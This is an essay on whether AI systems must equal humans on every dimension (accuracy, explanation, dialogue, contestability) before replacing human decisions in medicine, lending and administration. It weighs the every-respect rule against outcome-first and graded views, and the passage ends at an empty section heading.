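# Should AI have to match human performance in every respect before it replaces human judgement?

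## The question and the terms needed to discuss it

Machine-learning software now helps read mammograms, sort job applications, score borrowers and estimate whether a defendant will offend again. In many of these settings a person still decides, and ethicists, doctors and regulators disagree about when the software may decide instead. An AI system can be more accurate than the people who now do the work but worse at giving reasons, answering questions, or treating a patient unlike those in its training data. Some people think it should equal humans in all these respects before it replaces them, others think better results are enough, and others take positions in between.

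In a Twitter post of 20 February 2020, Geoffrey Hinton, one of the computer scientists who developed the neural networks behind current AI, asked readers to imagine that they had cancer and could choose between two surgeons. One was a human with an 80% cure rate. The other was a "black box" AI that had a 90% cure rate but could not explain how it worked. He asked whether they wanted the AI surgeon to be illegal. *Bias and the Myth of the Objective Average*, an essay on medical evidence, quotes the post in full.

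By those numbers, the AI surgeon cures ten more people in every hundred, and its only disadvantage is that it can't explain how it works. But the post combines two questions: which surgeon a patient would choose, and whether the AI surgeon should be illegal. Ricardo Baeza-Yates, in *Una dicotomía engañosa y una paradoja ética* ("A misleading dichotomy and an ethical paradox"), points out that if the law forbade the AI surgeon, the patient would have no choice. A patient might pick the human and still oppose a ban. Hinton did not ask what a hospital should provide by default. That question matters more for a task like diagnosis, since few patients choose who reads their scan.

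He also didn't say which patients the two figures come from. The AI researcher Kate Crawford replied by asking about the 10% whom the AI surgeon fails. If its training data included too many white men, it might do consistently worse for women and for Black patients, and 90% would overstate a woman's chance of being cured. *Bias and the Myth of the Objective Average* asks how far the AI surgeon's failures overlap with the human's. If the AI surgeon fails only on the most severe tumours, and the human fails on all of those too, then every patient should go to the AI surgeon, and 90% is the most that anyone can achieve. Suppose instead that the two averages are the same, but the AI surgeon fails on tumours of unusual shape and the human on small ones. A hospital that can identify these tumours beforehand would then cure more patients by sending some to each surgeon, and it could in principle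 cure everyone if no tumour is both small and oddly shaped.

Patients may also have questions or objections. Baeza-Yates describes a patient who wants to know whether her cancer is ordinary enough for the machine, and who has to ask the human doctor because the AI surgeon can't explain anything. A patient with throat cancer might accept a lower chance of cure to keep her voice, but a cure rate doesn't measure whether anyone asked her.

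A *dimension* is any respect in which a decision process can be better or worse. Examples are cure rate, fairness between groups, explanation, dialogue, and accountability (having someone who answers for a mistake). Hinton specified only cure rate and explanation.

### Replacement and advice

Baeza-Yates has another reason for calling the choice misleading. He would prefer a human surgeon with AI support, which Hinton did not offer. He thus prefers advice to replacement. In *advice*, an AI system gives its output to a person, who then makes the decision. In *replacement*, the output takes effect without a person making the decision afresh.

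Mammography at Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston is an example of AI used for advice. The hospital's head of breast imaging told Undark, in *Unpacking the Black Box in Artificial Intelligence for Medicine*, that a deep learning model processed all 50,000 of its screening mammograms each year and that radiologists received the results. The radiologists still read the images.

Utah is moving towards replacing physicians' judgement in prescription renewals with a chatbot from the company Doctronic. According to AP's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), the patient confirms her identity and answers questions about her medical history, and the chatbot checks a national pharmacy database for a valid prescription. If it finds no problem, it can send the renewal to a local pharmacy. Physicians review every order during the first phase, so the chatbot has not yet replaced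 their judgement. The company expects to fully automate renewals soon, which need not involve any change to the software. In the first five months, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. The sample was small and the company's own physicians supplied the data, but on these figures physicians disagreed with roughly one recommendation in eleven, and under replacement those renewals would have gone through.

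The line between assisting human judgement and replacing it is less sharp in practice than on paper. A physician who approves every AI-generated order without reading it is not making a separate decision, whatever the rules call the arrangement. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, argues that having humans merely check outputs largely replaces their decision-making. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, uses a finer scale in a discussion paper of August 2026. FDA Law Blog's *Regulating a Moving Target* lists its four steps: software that gives information without directing anyone, software that directs an action, software that acts under a clinician's supervision, and software that acts alone.

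### Measures of accuracy

A diagnosis can miss a disease or find one that isn't there, and a single accuracy figure combines both errors. *Sensitivity* is the share of people with the disease whom the process correctly identifies. *Specificity* is the share of people without the disease whom it correctly clears. *Average accuracy* is the share of all patients whom it classifies correctly. The table uses invented figures for 1,000 patients, 50 of whom have the disease.

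| | Doctor | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients found (of 50) | 45 | 35 |
| Ill patients missed | 5 | 15 |
| Healthy patients cleared (of 950) | 855 | 931 |
| Healthy patients wrongly flagged | 95 | 19 |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 70% |
| Specificity | 90% | 98% |
| Average accuracy | 90% | 96.6% |

The AI system is right more often than the doctor but misses three times as many ill patients. This is possible because 95% of the patients are healthy, so average accuracy mostly measures how well a process classifies healthy people. A process that declared all 1,000 patients healthy would be 95% accurate, which is higher than the doctor's accuracy, but would identify none of the ill patients.

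Which process is better depends on how harmful each kind of error is. The AI system spares 76 healthy people a false alarm but misses ten more who are ill, so it is better only if a missed case is less than 7.6 times as bad as a false alarm. Anna Goldenberg, who builds such models at the SickKids Research Institute in Toronto, told Undark that for small tumours or the first signs of a cardiac arrest, missed cases are the serious problem and false alarms much less so, although doctors may stop paying attention to a system that raises too many. Hospitals can often adjust the balance, because many systems produce a score, and lowering the cut-off for "ill" raises sensitivity but reduces specificity. Any verdict based on the table above therefore applies to the AI system at only one setting.

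### Explanation, dialogue and contestability

Hinton's AI surgeon "cannot explain how it works". According to Buijsman, the operators of a neural network have access to every operation it performs, but there are too many to survey, and an individual calculation is hard to interpret. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* borrows a distinction from the computer scientist Anders Søgaard between training opacity and inference opacity. Training opacity means that experts cannot tell how the training data led to the model's internal settings. Inference opacity means that they cannot tell by inspection why the model gives a particular output for a particular input, which is the problem a patient faces when asking "why me?"

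She could be asking for either of two things. One is a *causal explanation*, an account of what actually produced a decision. Take the Epic Sepsis Model, a program that warns hospital staff of sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection). *Beyond Explainability*, Hackstadt's essay for Santa Clara University's ethics centre, describes a 2021 investigation which found that the program relied on signs that the clinician already suspected sepsis. The causal explanation of an alarm might be that a doctor had just ordered a test for the condition.

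A *justification* is an account of why a decision is reasonable, given the facts and the standards of the field. A justification for the same alarm might be that the patient has an infection, her blood pressure is falling and she is confused, so she needs treatment now. The alarm can be justified even though its actual cause was a poor one. The same applies to human decisions. *Bias and the Myth of the Objective Average* observes that a surgeon who says why she made a cut is reporting, in hindsight, why she thinks she made it. Her report may justify the cut and still be wrong about what caused her to make it.

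Designers have two main ways of showing what caused a model's output. They can build an *interpretable model*, whose calculation a person can follow, such as a bedside rule that gives one point each for rapid breathing, low blood pressure and confusion and raises an alarm at two points. Whether such models have to be less accurate is disputed. Or they can keep an opaque model and add a *post hoc explanation*, which a separate method produces after the decision by approximating the model. For example, a radiologist might see a heat map over a mammogram, marking the regions that seem to have influenced the output most. The approximation is never complete because, as Hackstadt notes, one that fully matched the original model would be the original model. Language models can also write a fluent paragraph of reasons for a diagnosis on request. Those reasons may justify the diagnosis well, but the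 paragraph's fluency is not evidence that they produced it.

*Dialogue* is an exchange in which the person affected can ask questions, add facts, object and have the decision reconsidered. Daniel Aaron, a physician and legal scholar at the University of Utah, gave Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm* the example of a patient who mentions a headache or a rash during a visit for a prescription renewal, and a clinician who then works out whether the drug is responsible. The patient did not know the symptom mattered, so a form would have missed it unless someone had thought to include a question about it.

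*Contestability* is the practical ability to challenge a decision and have it changed. If a hospital ranks a patient low for a transplant because her record wrongly lists a second illness, she can contest the ranking if somebody has the power and the duty to correct the record and rank her again. She can do this by letter to an appeals panel, without much dialogue. Conversely, a doctor may listen carefully to a patient and still leave her no way to challenge his refusal.

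### Choosing the comparator

Baecker (2020), in a set of lecture slides titled *What Society Must Require from AI*, relays a question that the AI critics Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis ask of anyone who claims that a system is better than people, namely which people, and under what circumstances. The answer is the *comparator*, the human performance that the AI system is measured against. Changing the comparator can change whether the system counts as better, even if the system itself stays the same.

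Hinton's 80% cure rate would in practice be an average over many surgical teams. His AI surgeon cures more patients than that average but fewer than a team that cures 95%, so a patient who can reach such a team has no reason to switch. A weaker AI surgeon that cures 70% does worse than the average human surgeon, but it could still cure more patients overall. If only seven in ten patients reach a human surgeon in time and the other three die, the existing service cures 56% of all patients (80% of 70%), while the weaker AI surgeon would cure 70% if everyone could reach it. Where there is no surgeon at all, the alternative is untreated cancer, so even a system far below any professional standard would do better. This assumes that the surgeon will stay absent, which is partly up to whoever pays for the service.

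Regulators face the same choice. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) presents the pilot as a response to provider shortages and cost barriers, so the alternative for some patients is a late renewal or none. Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, told AP that AI prescribing should have to meet rigorous standards like those for human doctors, who train and take exams for years. According to Digital Health Insights' *FDA floats "board exam" model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026), the FDA's discussion paper raises both a panel of qualified clinicians and a "median clinician in practice" as possible benchmarks. It leaves open whether the comparison should be with generalists or specialists. A skin-cancer program could plausibly outperform the median family doctor but fall short of a panel of dermatologists.

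Evaluators also have to choose whom to compare the AI with on each dimension. If they choose the best diagnostician for accuracy, the most patient family doctor for dialogue and the clearest teacher for explanation, they set a combined standard that no single physician meets. "At least as good" needs a margin too. Trial designers fix one in advance when they test for *non-inferiority*, meaning that a new process is not worse than the old one by more than that margin.

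### Four positions

Under the *every-respect rule*, an AI system must be at least as good as the human process in every relevant respect before it replaces that process. Baecker, a Toronto computer scientist, takes a position close to this rule. His list of what AI needs for consequential work such as diagnosis includes common sense, an understanding of context, compassion and a sense of justice.

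On the *outcome-first view*, institutions should use whichever process gives better results for those affected, even if its decisions cannot be explained. Buijsman attributes this view to the ethicist Alex John London, the philosopher Maya Krishnan and others, who treat explanation as secondary once a system is reliable enough.

The *explanation-owed view* is that institutions owe people reasons for certain decisions about them, however accurate the process is. According to Buijsman's survey, its defenders base this duty on factors such as a person's autonomy, her ability to advocate for herself, and the legitimacy of the decision.

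On the *graded view*, what an AI system must show depends on the task, the harm an error does and how independently the system acts. The FDA's discussion paper, released for comment and not as policy, sketches one version of this view. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that, in this version, the evidence required could rise with the software's autonomy and with the consequences of relying on a wrong output.

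## The case for requiring AI to match humans in every respect

In *The ethics of artificial intelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, make an early argument for judging software by more than its accuracy. They imagine a bank whose software recommends which mortgage applications to approve. The software never sees an applicant's race, but the approval rate for Black applicants keeps falling. When someone tests it with ten equally qualified applicants, it accepts the white ones and rejects the Black ones. The bank may never find out why if the software is a complicated neural network, but if it is a decision tree, which sorts cases through a series of readable questions, an auditor may discover that it marks people down for having lived in poor neighbourhoods.

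Bostrom and Yudkowsky argue that software that takes over work with a social side "inherits the social requirements" of that work. They name responsibility, transparency, auditability, incorruptibility and predictability, and add "a tendency to not make innocent victims scream with helpless frustration". Several of these have little to do with average accuracy. Courts follow precedent, even if a new reading would be better, so that people can sign a contract knowing how a judge will read it. A luggage scanner has to spot a pistol even when a smuggler has packed something beside it to confuse the software. Somebody also has to answer for failures, but officials may prefer to defer to a program because they take the blame if they override it and turn out to be wrong.

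They write that these criteria "must be considered" in any algorithm meant to replace human judgement of social functions. That requirement is weaker than the every-respect rule. A bank could consider transparency and then give it up in exchange for fewer bad loans. The rule forbids this, because under it no gain on one dimension can make up for a loss on another. People weigh gains against losses in most decisions, so a defender of the rule has to explain why they shouldn't do so here.

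Baecker comes closer to the rule. He expects a physician to be competent and fair, to be open to discussing a decision, to explain its logic as far as the patient's medical knowledge allows, and to answer for mistakes. He adds that hospital staff help patients know what to expect by telling them whether they are specialists, residents or students, while most chatbots at the time gave no sign of their competence. But he doesn't state the strict rule. He thinks algorithms will eventually do most of the driving, and he ends by asking readers whether his expectations are unreasonable.

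Many physicians fall short of Baecker's expectations. If the doctors at a clinic rarely discuss anything, an AI system that discusses just as little would match them on dialogue. The expectations therefore work better as a minimum for any decision-maker, human or not, than as a requirement that AI match humans. A minimum requires more of the AI than matching does where the human service is poor, and less where it is excellent.

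### Several services in one job

The most persuasive argument for the rule is that a job includes more than the task on which AI is compared with humans. A physician who makes a diagnosis also explains it, reassures the patient, notices what the patient leaves out, and hears the complaint if she was wrong. Kao (2025) writes in *What Makes a Good Physician?* that patients expect comfort, compassion and empathy as well as skill and judgement. If a hospital replaces a physician because software is better at diagnosis alone, it loses everything else she did in the appointment, including services that nobody had listed because they came with her. A Council of Europe report warns that AI systems could be more efficient than human care and still provide worse care, with fewer face-to-face meetings.

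In *The Automated Administrative State*, Citron and Calo (2020) describe how American agencies short of money automated decisions about public benefits. The systems cut or ended people's benefits without explanation. They also kept no audit trail, so claimants who wanted to challenge a decision struggled to find out what had gone wrong.

Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2023), in *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness in machine learning, argue that such losses are easy to overlook because people tend to compare software with one person making up her mind. Employers, lenders and universities rarely leave a decision to one person. They have formal rules, checks that the deciders use the right information, and chances to object. Software can remove these protections even when it applies the same criteria as the staff did. The chapter gives the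 example of a system for deciding who qualified for a state-provided caregiver. An assessor entered that one person had no foot problems because the person was an amputee, a fact the form had no place for. An applicant can also tell a loan officer that her credit file contains an error, but an online form may give her no way to say so.

The weak point in this argument is that an institution can separate the services again. A hospital could let software read the scans and pay a nurse to explain the results and take questions. Someone must still provide those services, but it needn't be the software, so the rule makes more sense as a comparison of the whole new process with the whole old one. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan think that institutions could often add such protections but are reluctant to, because they reduce the savings that made automation attractive. If so, a hospital probably won't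 hire the nurse voluntarily, but the rule would require it to.

### Qualities that nobody measures

A university that wants to automate admissions with machine learning has to choose what the software predicts. Grades are convenient because the university already has the data. The software then ranks applicants by predicted grades, which favours people likely to take easy courses and gives no weight to what an applicant might add to campus life. Admissions officers have several goals and never had to write them all down. Software that predicts only grades will serve the other goals only if they happen to correlate with grades.

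Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan discuss a health system that used an algorithm to choose patients for extra care. Its developers had it predict healthcare costs as a stand-in for medical need. Black patients cost less than equally sick patients of other races, because of disparities in who seeks care and who receives it, so the algorithm underestimated how much they would benefit. They add that the health system's real goal may have been to cut costs, in which case a better proxy would not have solved the problem. Strandburg (2019) gives a similar example from criminal justice in *Rulemaking and Inscrutable Automated Decision Tools*. A judge deciding on pretrial release wants to know whether the defendant will commit a serious crime, but the available records may only show arrests for any crime.

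Human rule-making can fail in the same way. According to research by Rebecca Johnson and Simone Zhang that the chapter reports, American housing authorities rank veterans above households with especially heavy rents. They rarely say why, although helping those households seems closer to the purpose of housing assistance. Having to choose a prediction target would have forced them to state their goal. So the remedy for a neglected quality is often to measure it, as evaluators can with error rates among different groups of patients. The argument supports requiring parity mainly where measurement is poor. Comfort, for example, has no agreed scale, so an evaluator weighing it against a precise accuracy figure will probably give it too little weight.

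### Gains and losses that fall on different people

Suppose that physicians diagnose 900 of 1,000 patients correctly, and that software diagnoses 950 correctly but can't answer questions. At least 850 patients would get the right diagnosis either way. Replacing physicians with the software wouldn't improve these patients' diagnoses, and they would lose the chance to have their questions answered. The software may still do more good overall, but that total combines benefits to some patients with losses to others, and the patients who benefit don't compensate the rest.

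If all patients run the same risk of being worse off, there is a good argument for replacing the conversation with a more accurate AI. No patient knows in advance whether she will lose, and many would give up the conversation for a better chance of a correct diagnosis. The argument is much weaker when someone could have predicted who would lose. People with an unusual illness, an error in their records or a poor command of the language have the most to lose when they can no longer add facts, and they may not benefit from the higher accuracy either.

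Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan raise a related problem with decisions based on limited information. Philosophers and lawyers have defended such decisions by arguing that collecting more information isn't worth the expense. But this argument leaves out which groups bear the burden, and the institution usually considers only its own gains and losses. A car insurer may see no point in finding out how well the owner of a red sports car drives, though a careful owner would gladly provide the evidence. Automated systems often exclude information that people would volunteer with almost no expense or effort for anyone.

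Requiring AI to match humans on every dimension prevents an institution from accepting a loss for one group in exchange for a gain for another, at least when the loss and the gain show up on different dimensions. If they show up on the same dimension, an average across groups can hide the loss unless evaluators also compare the groups separately.

### Why institutions ask people for reasons

Strandburg, a law professor at New York University, thinks institutions require people to give reasons because people are inscrutable and prone to bias and error. In her view, critics of all these demands misunderstand that purpose when they object, as they often do, that software shouldn't have to explain itself because humans are black boxes too. Institutions don't expect an accurate report of anyone's thought process. Writing down reasons makes a decision-maker notice gaps in her argument, and the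 prospect of critics reading them discourages sloppiness and favouritism. Reasons also let a court or the public check whether a rule serves its purpose, and they show people subject to the rule that the authority regards them as able to reason about it.

Opaque software can still meet many of these demands. Strandburg notes that its developers can explain in ordinary language what the software predicts, which facts it considers, where the training data came from, how it performed in tests, and how officials should combine its output with other evidence. They can't explain how the model gets from the facts to the prediction. This matters most for unusual cases, because people are fairly good at reading a rule and thinking of situations it would handle badly.

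Her example is a model that researchers trained to sort pneumonia patients by risk. An opaque version did very well in tests. The researchers also built a less accurate version that they could read, and found that it rated patients with asthma as low risk. These patients are at high risk, but hospitals had routinely sent them to intensive care, so their outcomes in the data were good. The opaque model had presumably learned the same thing, but the researchers couldn't have detected it there. They didn't foresee the problem, although they could have done so without reading either model.

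Strandburg leaves open the use of opaque models. She sees weighing the remaining doubt about unusual cases against the benefits as a value judgement for those who set the system's goals, including the public where appropriate. Her view allows the kind of trade-off that the every-respect rule forbids.

Generative AI has since made part of her argument harder to apply. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) asks whether it is legal and moral for such software to make it easy for legal decision-makers to justify their decisions, using Nevada's referees as its example. If referees have software write their reasons, the text may be as good as before, but they haven't had to find the gaps in their own arguments. An evaluator who compares only the quality of the written reasons would miss that loss.

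### What people in four countries wanted

Woodruff, Asare Anderson and colleagues (2020), in *A cold, technical decision-maker*, asked members of the public what they want from a decision-maker. The team, mostly from Google and the research firm Ipsos, ran five three-hour workshops in late 2019, two in Germany and one each in Finland, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each workshop had 12 participants, who were introduced to AI and then discussed scenarios on stroke diagnosis, job applications, credit scores and facial recognition by police. In each scenario they chose among systems with 75%, 85% and 95% accuracy, where the more accurate systems offered less explanation, appeal or oversight.

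The researchers summarised how participants saw the strengths of each kind of decision-maker.

| Quality | Humans do it well | AI does it well |
|---|---|---|
| Speed, scale, consistency | No | Yes |
| Objectivity | No | Mixed |
| Accuracy, explanation, chance to challenge | Mixed | Mixed |
| Negotiation, human touch, subjective judgement | Yes | No |
| Straightforward decisions | Yes | Yes |

The researchers use the term *negotiability* for a person's ability to ask an institution to go beyond its own criteria, for instance because her child fell out of a tree and the medical bills left her unable to pay her debts. This differs from contesting a decision, which means arguing that it was wrong by those criteria. One participant in the United States said she might phone her credit card company at eleven and again at one and get two different answers. Some participants saw such inconsistency,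 which institutions usually consider a fault, as a second chance that they expected to lose under automation.

Others were afraid of being among the 5% of people the most accurate system gets wrong. A German participant worried that if every employer used the same system, a thousand applications would all get the same rejection. Human deciders have an advantage here because there are many of them and they differ, which comparing one AI system with one person would not reveal.

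Yet participants did not ask AI to match humans on everything. For stroke, many put accuracy and speed first, and one Finn said that a good explanation is little comfort to someone already in a casket. For a red-light ticket, some saw no need for an explanation at all. Woodruff and colleagues conclude that priorities varied with the situation, and that the severity of the consequences was often not the deciding factor. It also mattered whether the decision was mechanical or subjective, and whether the person would get another chance elsewhere or could do anything useful with an explanation.

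Sixty people discussing hypothetical cases can't show how common these views are, and the researchers sometimes exaggerated the trade-offs to provoke discussion. The table also records what people believed about AI roughly three years before ChatGPT appeared, so it is better evidence of the qualities people value than of the ones AI systems lack today.

### Does the rule just protect whatever exists?

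One objection is that the rule favours whichever process came first. Suppose a hospital uses software that diagnoses patients with 95% accuracy but gives no explanations, and someone proposes replacing it with a physician who explains well but is right 85% of the time. If a replacement must match the existing process in every respect, the physician would be rejected for being less accurate. But if the same physician had been there first, treating the same patients, the software would be rejected for not explaining its diagnoses.

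A defender can reply that it matters somewhat which process came first, because people know the faults of an old process and have learned to work around them. Bostrom and Yudkowsky's point about precedent also applies, since people plan their lives around institutions they can predict. Replacement can be hard to undo once the staff have gone. One German participant in the workshops was ready to accept an opaque system that outperformed doctors, but worried that knowledge of the disease would disappear.

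These are good reasons to put the burden of proof on AI, but they don't justify a standard that no gain in accuracy, however large, could meet. *Algorithmic Accountability in the Administrative State* (Engstrom and Ho, 2019) addresses the worry more directly. It proposes requiring agencies that use such tools to reserve a random set of cases for people to decide. The agency could then keep checking the software against human decisions, and some of its staff would stay in practice.

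### Can a trivial shortfall block a large gain?

The strict rule treats a tiny shortfall the same as a huge one. In the workshops' stroke scenario, the 75% system was about as accurate as a non-specialist doctor, and the 95% system would correctly diagnose 200 more patients in every 1,000. The rule would not let the 95% system replace that doctor because it gives no explanation. It would also reject a system that explained everything but wrote slightly clumsier letters than the doctor.

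The best defence of the requirement is that trivial shortfalls are usually cheap to fix. If clumsy letters to patients can block the sale of an accurate diagnostic system, the company will improve the letters, and patients will get both. The requirement would also push institutions to provide a phone line for correcting records, which they tend to leave out because it costs money. But it doesn't help when no one knows how to fix the shortfall, as may be true of explaining a large neural network. Blocking the system then leaves some patients with wrong diagnoses that it would have avoided.

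Some dimensions also conflict. Bending the rules for callers with a good story makes a bank clerk both negotiable and inconsistent. Software that bent the rules as readily would be about as inconsistent. A much more consistent process would be less negotiable, so the rule would forbid the bank from introducing it, even if most customers would prefer it. Where two qualities trade off like this, the rule preserves whatever compromise the human staff happened to reach.

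Evaluators could relax the veto by setting a non-inferiority margin on each dimension, so that small shortfalls don't count. They would then have to decide how wide each margin should be. If they allow a wider margin for explanation in stroke care than in lending, they are already weighing explanation against other things.

### Where does the list of dimensions end?

Bostrom and Yudkowsky call their own list of criteria "by no means exhaustive". An opponent of any system can keep adding criteria until the system fails one, and each added test makes a good system more likely to fail by chance. People also disagree about whether a higher score is better. One American participant chose the least accurate facial recognition system because the police would trust it less and wouldn't use its matches as evidence.

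Professional standards for humans are also open-ended, and institutions follow a procedure to settle what they include. When an American agency makes a regulation, it ordinarily publishes a draft with its reasons, invites public comment, and responds to the main criticisms. A health authority could settle its list of dimensions the same way before anyone tests a system, so that neither the company nor its opponents could change the list after seeing the results. As Strandburg acknowledges, well-funded groups are better equipped to use this procedure, and many studies find that few individuals comment.

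### What does waiting cost?

While evaluators work through the list, people remain subject to the old process. Strandburg cites a study by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, who estimated that using machine learning in pretrial detention decisions could cut the jail population by 42% without increasing crime. If that estimate is even roughly right, each year of delay keeps many people in jail for no benefit to public safety. For anyone who, like London, treats explanation as secondary to reliability, this is a strong reason not to wait.

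The rule does less harm than it may seem to, because it restricts only replacement. A hospital can use the software as an adviser from the first day, so during the wait patients lose only whatever advantage the software alone has over a physician it advises. Where there is no physician to advise, the software is compared with no care at all, which it can easily match on explanation and dialogue.

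Trusting a system too early also causes harm. Over some twenty years, British courts convicted hundreds of postmasters of theft or fraud based on evidence from faulty software. The software was conventional rather than AI, but the case shows how long errors can persist when people have no effective way to dispute a computer's output.

### Limiting the rule to what matters to those affected

A narrower version of the rule would require AI to match humans only on the dimensions that matter to the people affected, so that minor shortfalls don't rule it out. In the workshops' stroke scenario, those dimensions would be accuracy and speed, so an opaque system that did better on both could replace the non-specialist. In credit scoring, they would include a way to find out why the lender said no. A British participant was at first inclined to choose the most accurate credit system, but then worried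 about being wrongly rejected with no way to learn why.

A dimension of performance should count as mattering to people if it affects their interests, and what they ask for is only part of the evidence. Few passengers would think to ask whether a luggage scanner resists manipulation, for example, but they have an obvious interest in it. The people affected can also disagree about what matters. British participants noted that a company screening job applications would want accuracy, while an applicant would want an explanation.

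Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan similarly base their requirements on the stakes of the decision. They see little need for a bank to let customers contest its fraud-detection model, since American law caps a cardholder's liability at $50 under certain conditions and the bank bears most of the cost of errors. For decisions that shape people's lives, they want the institution to show that its prediction target serves goals all stakeholders can accept, that the system is accurate, and that people have some recourse. A system could meet these minimum requirements and still be worse than a good caseworker at listening.

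The narrower version is stricter than that, because falling short in a single respect can still block replacement, though only if people have reason to care about that respect. A lender whose system is more accurate but whose decisions are harder to contest would have to give applicants back a way to contest them, or argue that better predictions for most applicants justify leaving some unable to correct a mistake.

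## The case for letting results decide

In 2019 Alex John London argued that hospitals usually have no good reason to reject a more accurate system merely because its outputs can't be explained. In *The Allure of Simplicity* (2023), Grote calls this position on medical AI reliabilism and credits London with stating it first.

1. An expert's explanation is a good reason to trust her when it draws on sound knowledge of causes.
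2. Medicine often lacks that knowledge, and doctors use many treatments without knowing how they work.
3. Even when doctors had a convincing theory, it often turned out to be false, and treatments based on it harmed patients.
4. Careful testing is therefore a better guide to whether a medical method works than a plausible account of why it should.
5. A less accurate method leaves more patients with missed diseases or needless tests, so anyone who prefers it has to show a benefit that makes up for this.
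6. A general requirement that medical AI be explainable comes with no such assurance, so regulators shouldn't impose one.

### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

London models the first premise on engineering. A structural engineer can say why an arch will hold, because she knows the loads, the materials and the mathematics that connects them. With her explanation, other people can check the design, and the client can see which features could change to save money. Similarly, the computer scientist William Swartout wrote in 1983 that a program advising physicians should justify its advice by sound medical principles, as a human consultant would.

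But doctors can rarely give explanations of that quality. They gave aspirin for pain relief for nearly a century without understanding how it worked, and they have prescribed lithium to stabilise mood for half a century without being sure why it works. London compares them to the people Aristotle called empirics, who knew from experience that eating chicken keeps people healthy but didn't know this was because it is a lean meat. Aristotle thought empirics often got better results than people who knew only the theory.

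The third premise rests on treatments that did have a convincing rationale. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less drastic operations because they believed removing as much breast tissue as possible would stop the cancer from returning. A series of clinical trials eventually showed that they were wrong. Oncologists gave women with late-stage breast cancer very high doses of chemotherapy followed by a bone marrow transplant, based on a theory of how the drugs worked that also proved false. Researchers tested large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A in people at high risk of lung cancer. They stopped the trial early because the people taking the supplements were developing cancer and dying at a higher rate than the comparison group.

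These cases are good evidence that doctors should test a treatment however sensible it sounds. They are weaker evidence about diagnosis, because a doctor who can't say how aspirin relieves pain can still say why she is giving it to this patient, who has a headache and no stomach ulcer. An opaque diagnostic system can't give that kind of reason for its conclusion about a patient. London replies that doctors often can't either. Their patients tend to differ from the people in clinical trials, for instance in being older or having several illnesses, so doctors judge from experience how well a treatment will suit them. London describes this judgement as a set of associations in the neural network in the doctor's head, which other people often can't inspect.

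He limits the argument to fields where people know little about the underlying causes, which excludes many decisions outside medicine. When a welfare agency decides whether someone qualifies for a caregiver, the criteria are in the agency's own rules, and nobody has to discover by experiment why an applicant meets them. The second premise is false in that case, so the agency can't use the history of aspirin to justify withholding its reasons.

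### Misreading a readable model

London also thinks that being able to read a model can mislead doctors. He mentions a model that linked a negative cocaine test in a patient's record to a higher chance of returning to hospital. The link may help predict who will return, but doctors can't learn from it how to keep anyone out of hospital. Someone who reads the model and mistakes its associations for causes may use it for a purpose nobody has tested.

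London applies this to the pneumonia model that Strandburg used to show the danger of opacity. He argues that the model was correct to rate patients with asthma as low risk, given the intensive care they usually received, but that it would be a mistake to use that rating to decide who needs intensive care. In his view, the lesson is to work out which questions the data can answer and use the model only for those.

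London is right about the prediction, but the researchers noticed the problem by reading a model. A trial on new patients might also have exposed it, though perhaps only after some people with asthma had gone without intensive care.

### Trusting a process that nobody can follow

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, ask what could justify a doctor in believing an output that she can't trace. They adapt a theory called computational reliabilism, which Durán and a co-author, Formanek, first worked out for computer simulations. On this theory, a person is justified in believing a result if it comes from a process that gives trustworthy results most of the time. Their example is an imaginary program, dose-AI, that calculates chemotherapy doses. Medical staff may trust its doses if they have evidence that the program is reliable. The theory recognises four main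 kinds of evidence:

- **Verification and validation.** Developers compare the program's calculations with known solutions and its results with experimental data.
- **Robustness analysis.** They check whether a result reflects something real or only a quirk of the model.
- **Track record.** They look at how earlier systems built and used in similar ways succeeded or failed.
- **Expert knowledge.** Specialists judge whether the results make sense.

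None of this requires seeing inside the program. Durán and Jongsma add that looking inside would help less than people expect. A heat map meant to explain the program's output comes from a second algorithm, which the doctor can't trace either, so she needs a reason to believe that it describes the first one correctly. This is a good objection to explanations generated after the fact, but it doesn't apply to a short bedside scoring rule, because the doctor can read the model itself. Durán and Jongsma are also inconsistent about transparency. They say that reliabilism doesn't require it, but later call it necessary, though not sufficient, for establishing that an algorithm is reliable. In *Response to our reviewers*, they acknowledge that many critics questioned reliabilism as an alternative to transparency.

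Grote's more practical complaint is that the theory doesn't specify how reliable a system must be. Under its formal definition, a reliable system's next results need only be more likely to be trustworthy than those of an unreliable process that got lucky. If the older program gets half its doses right, a new one that gets 55% right could count as reliable. A hospital would need minimum figures for accuracy and robustness before it could apply the theory to dose-AI, and Durán and Jongsma don't give any.

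Durán and Jongsma also deny that a justified belief is enough to justify acting on it. Suppose that a reliable algorithm warns that a premature baby is likely to develop sepsis. To keep the baby safe, some physicians would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for the first symptoms, because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never fall ill. Both groups believe the warning but weigh the risks differently, and the algorithm's reliability doesn't settle which of them is right. Durán and Jongsma conclude that replacing physicians altogether is unlikely and undesirable. In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) credit them with noting the limits of their claim, but "still see reasons for fear".

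A defender of the outcome-first view could answer that people can make this value judgement in advance. The hospital could decide that babies above a certain risk get antibiotics, and the software could apply that policy to everyone. The treatment would no longer depend on which physician was on duty, but parents who worried more about side effects would have no say. Durán and Jongsma point out that the problem in such a case is the lack of choice, and that a perfectly transparent system could have the same problem. They suggest that software should offer several suitable treatments with their risks, so that patients can choose by their own values. An opaque system could do that, so software could take over the diagnosis while the patient and a physician still decide on the treatment.

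### The charge of a double standard

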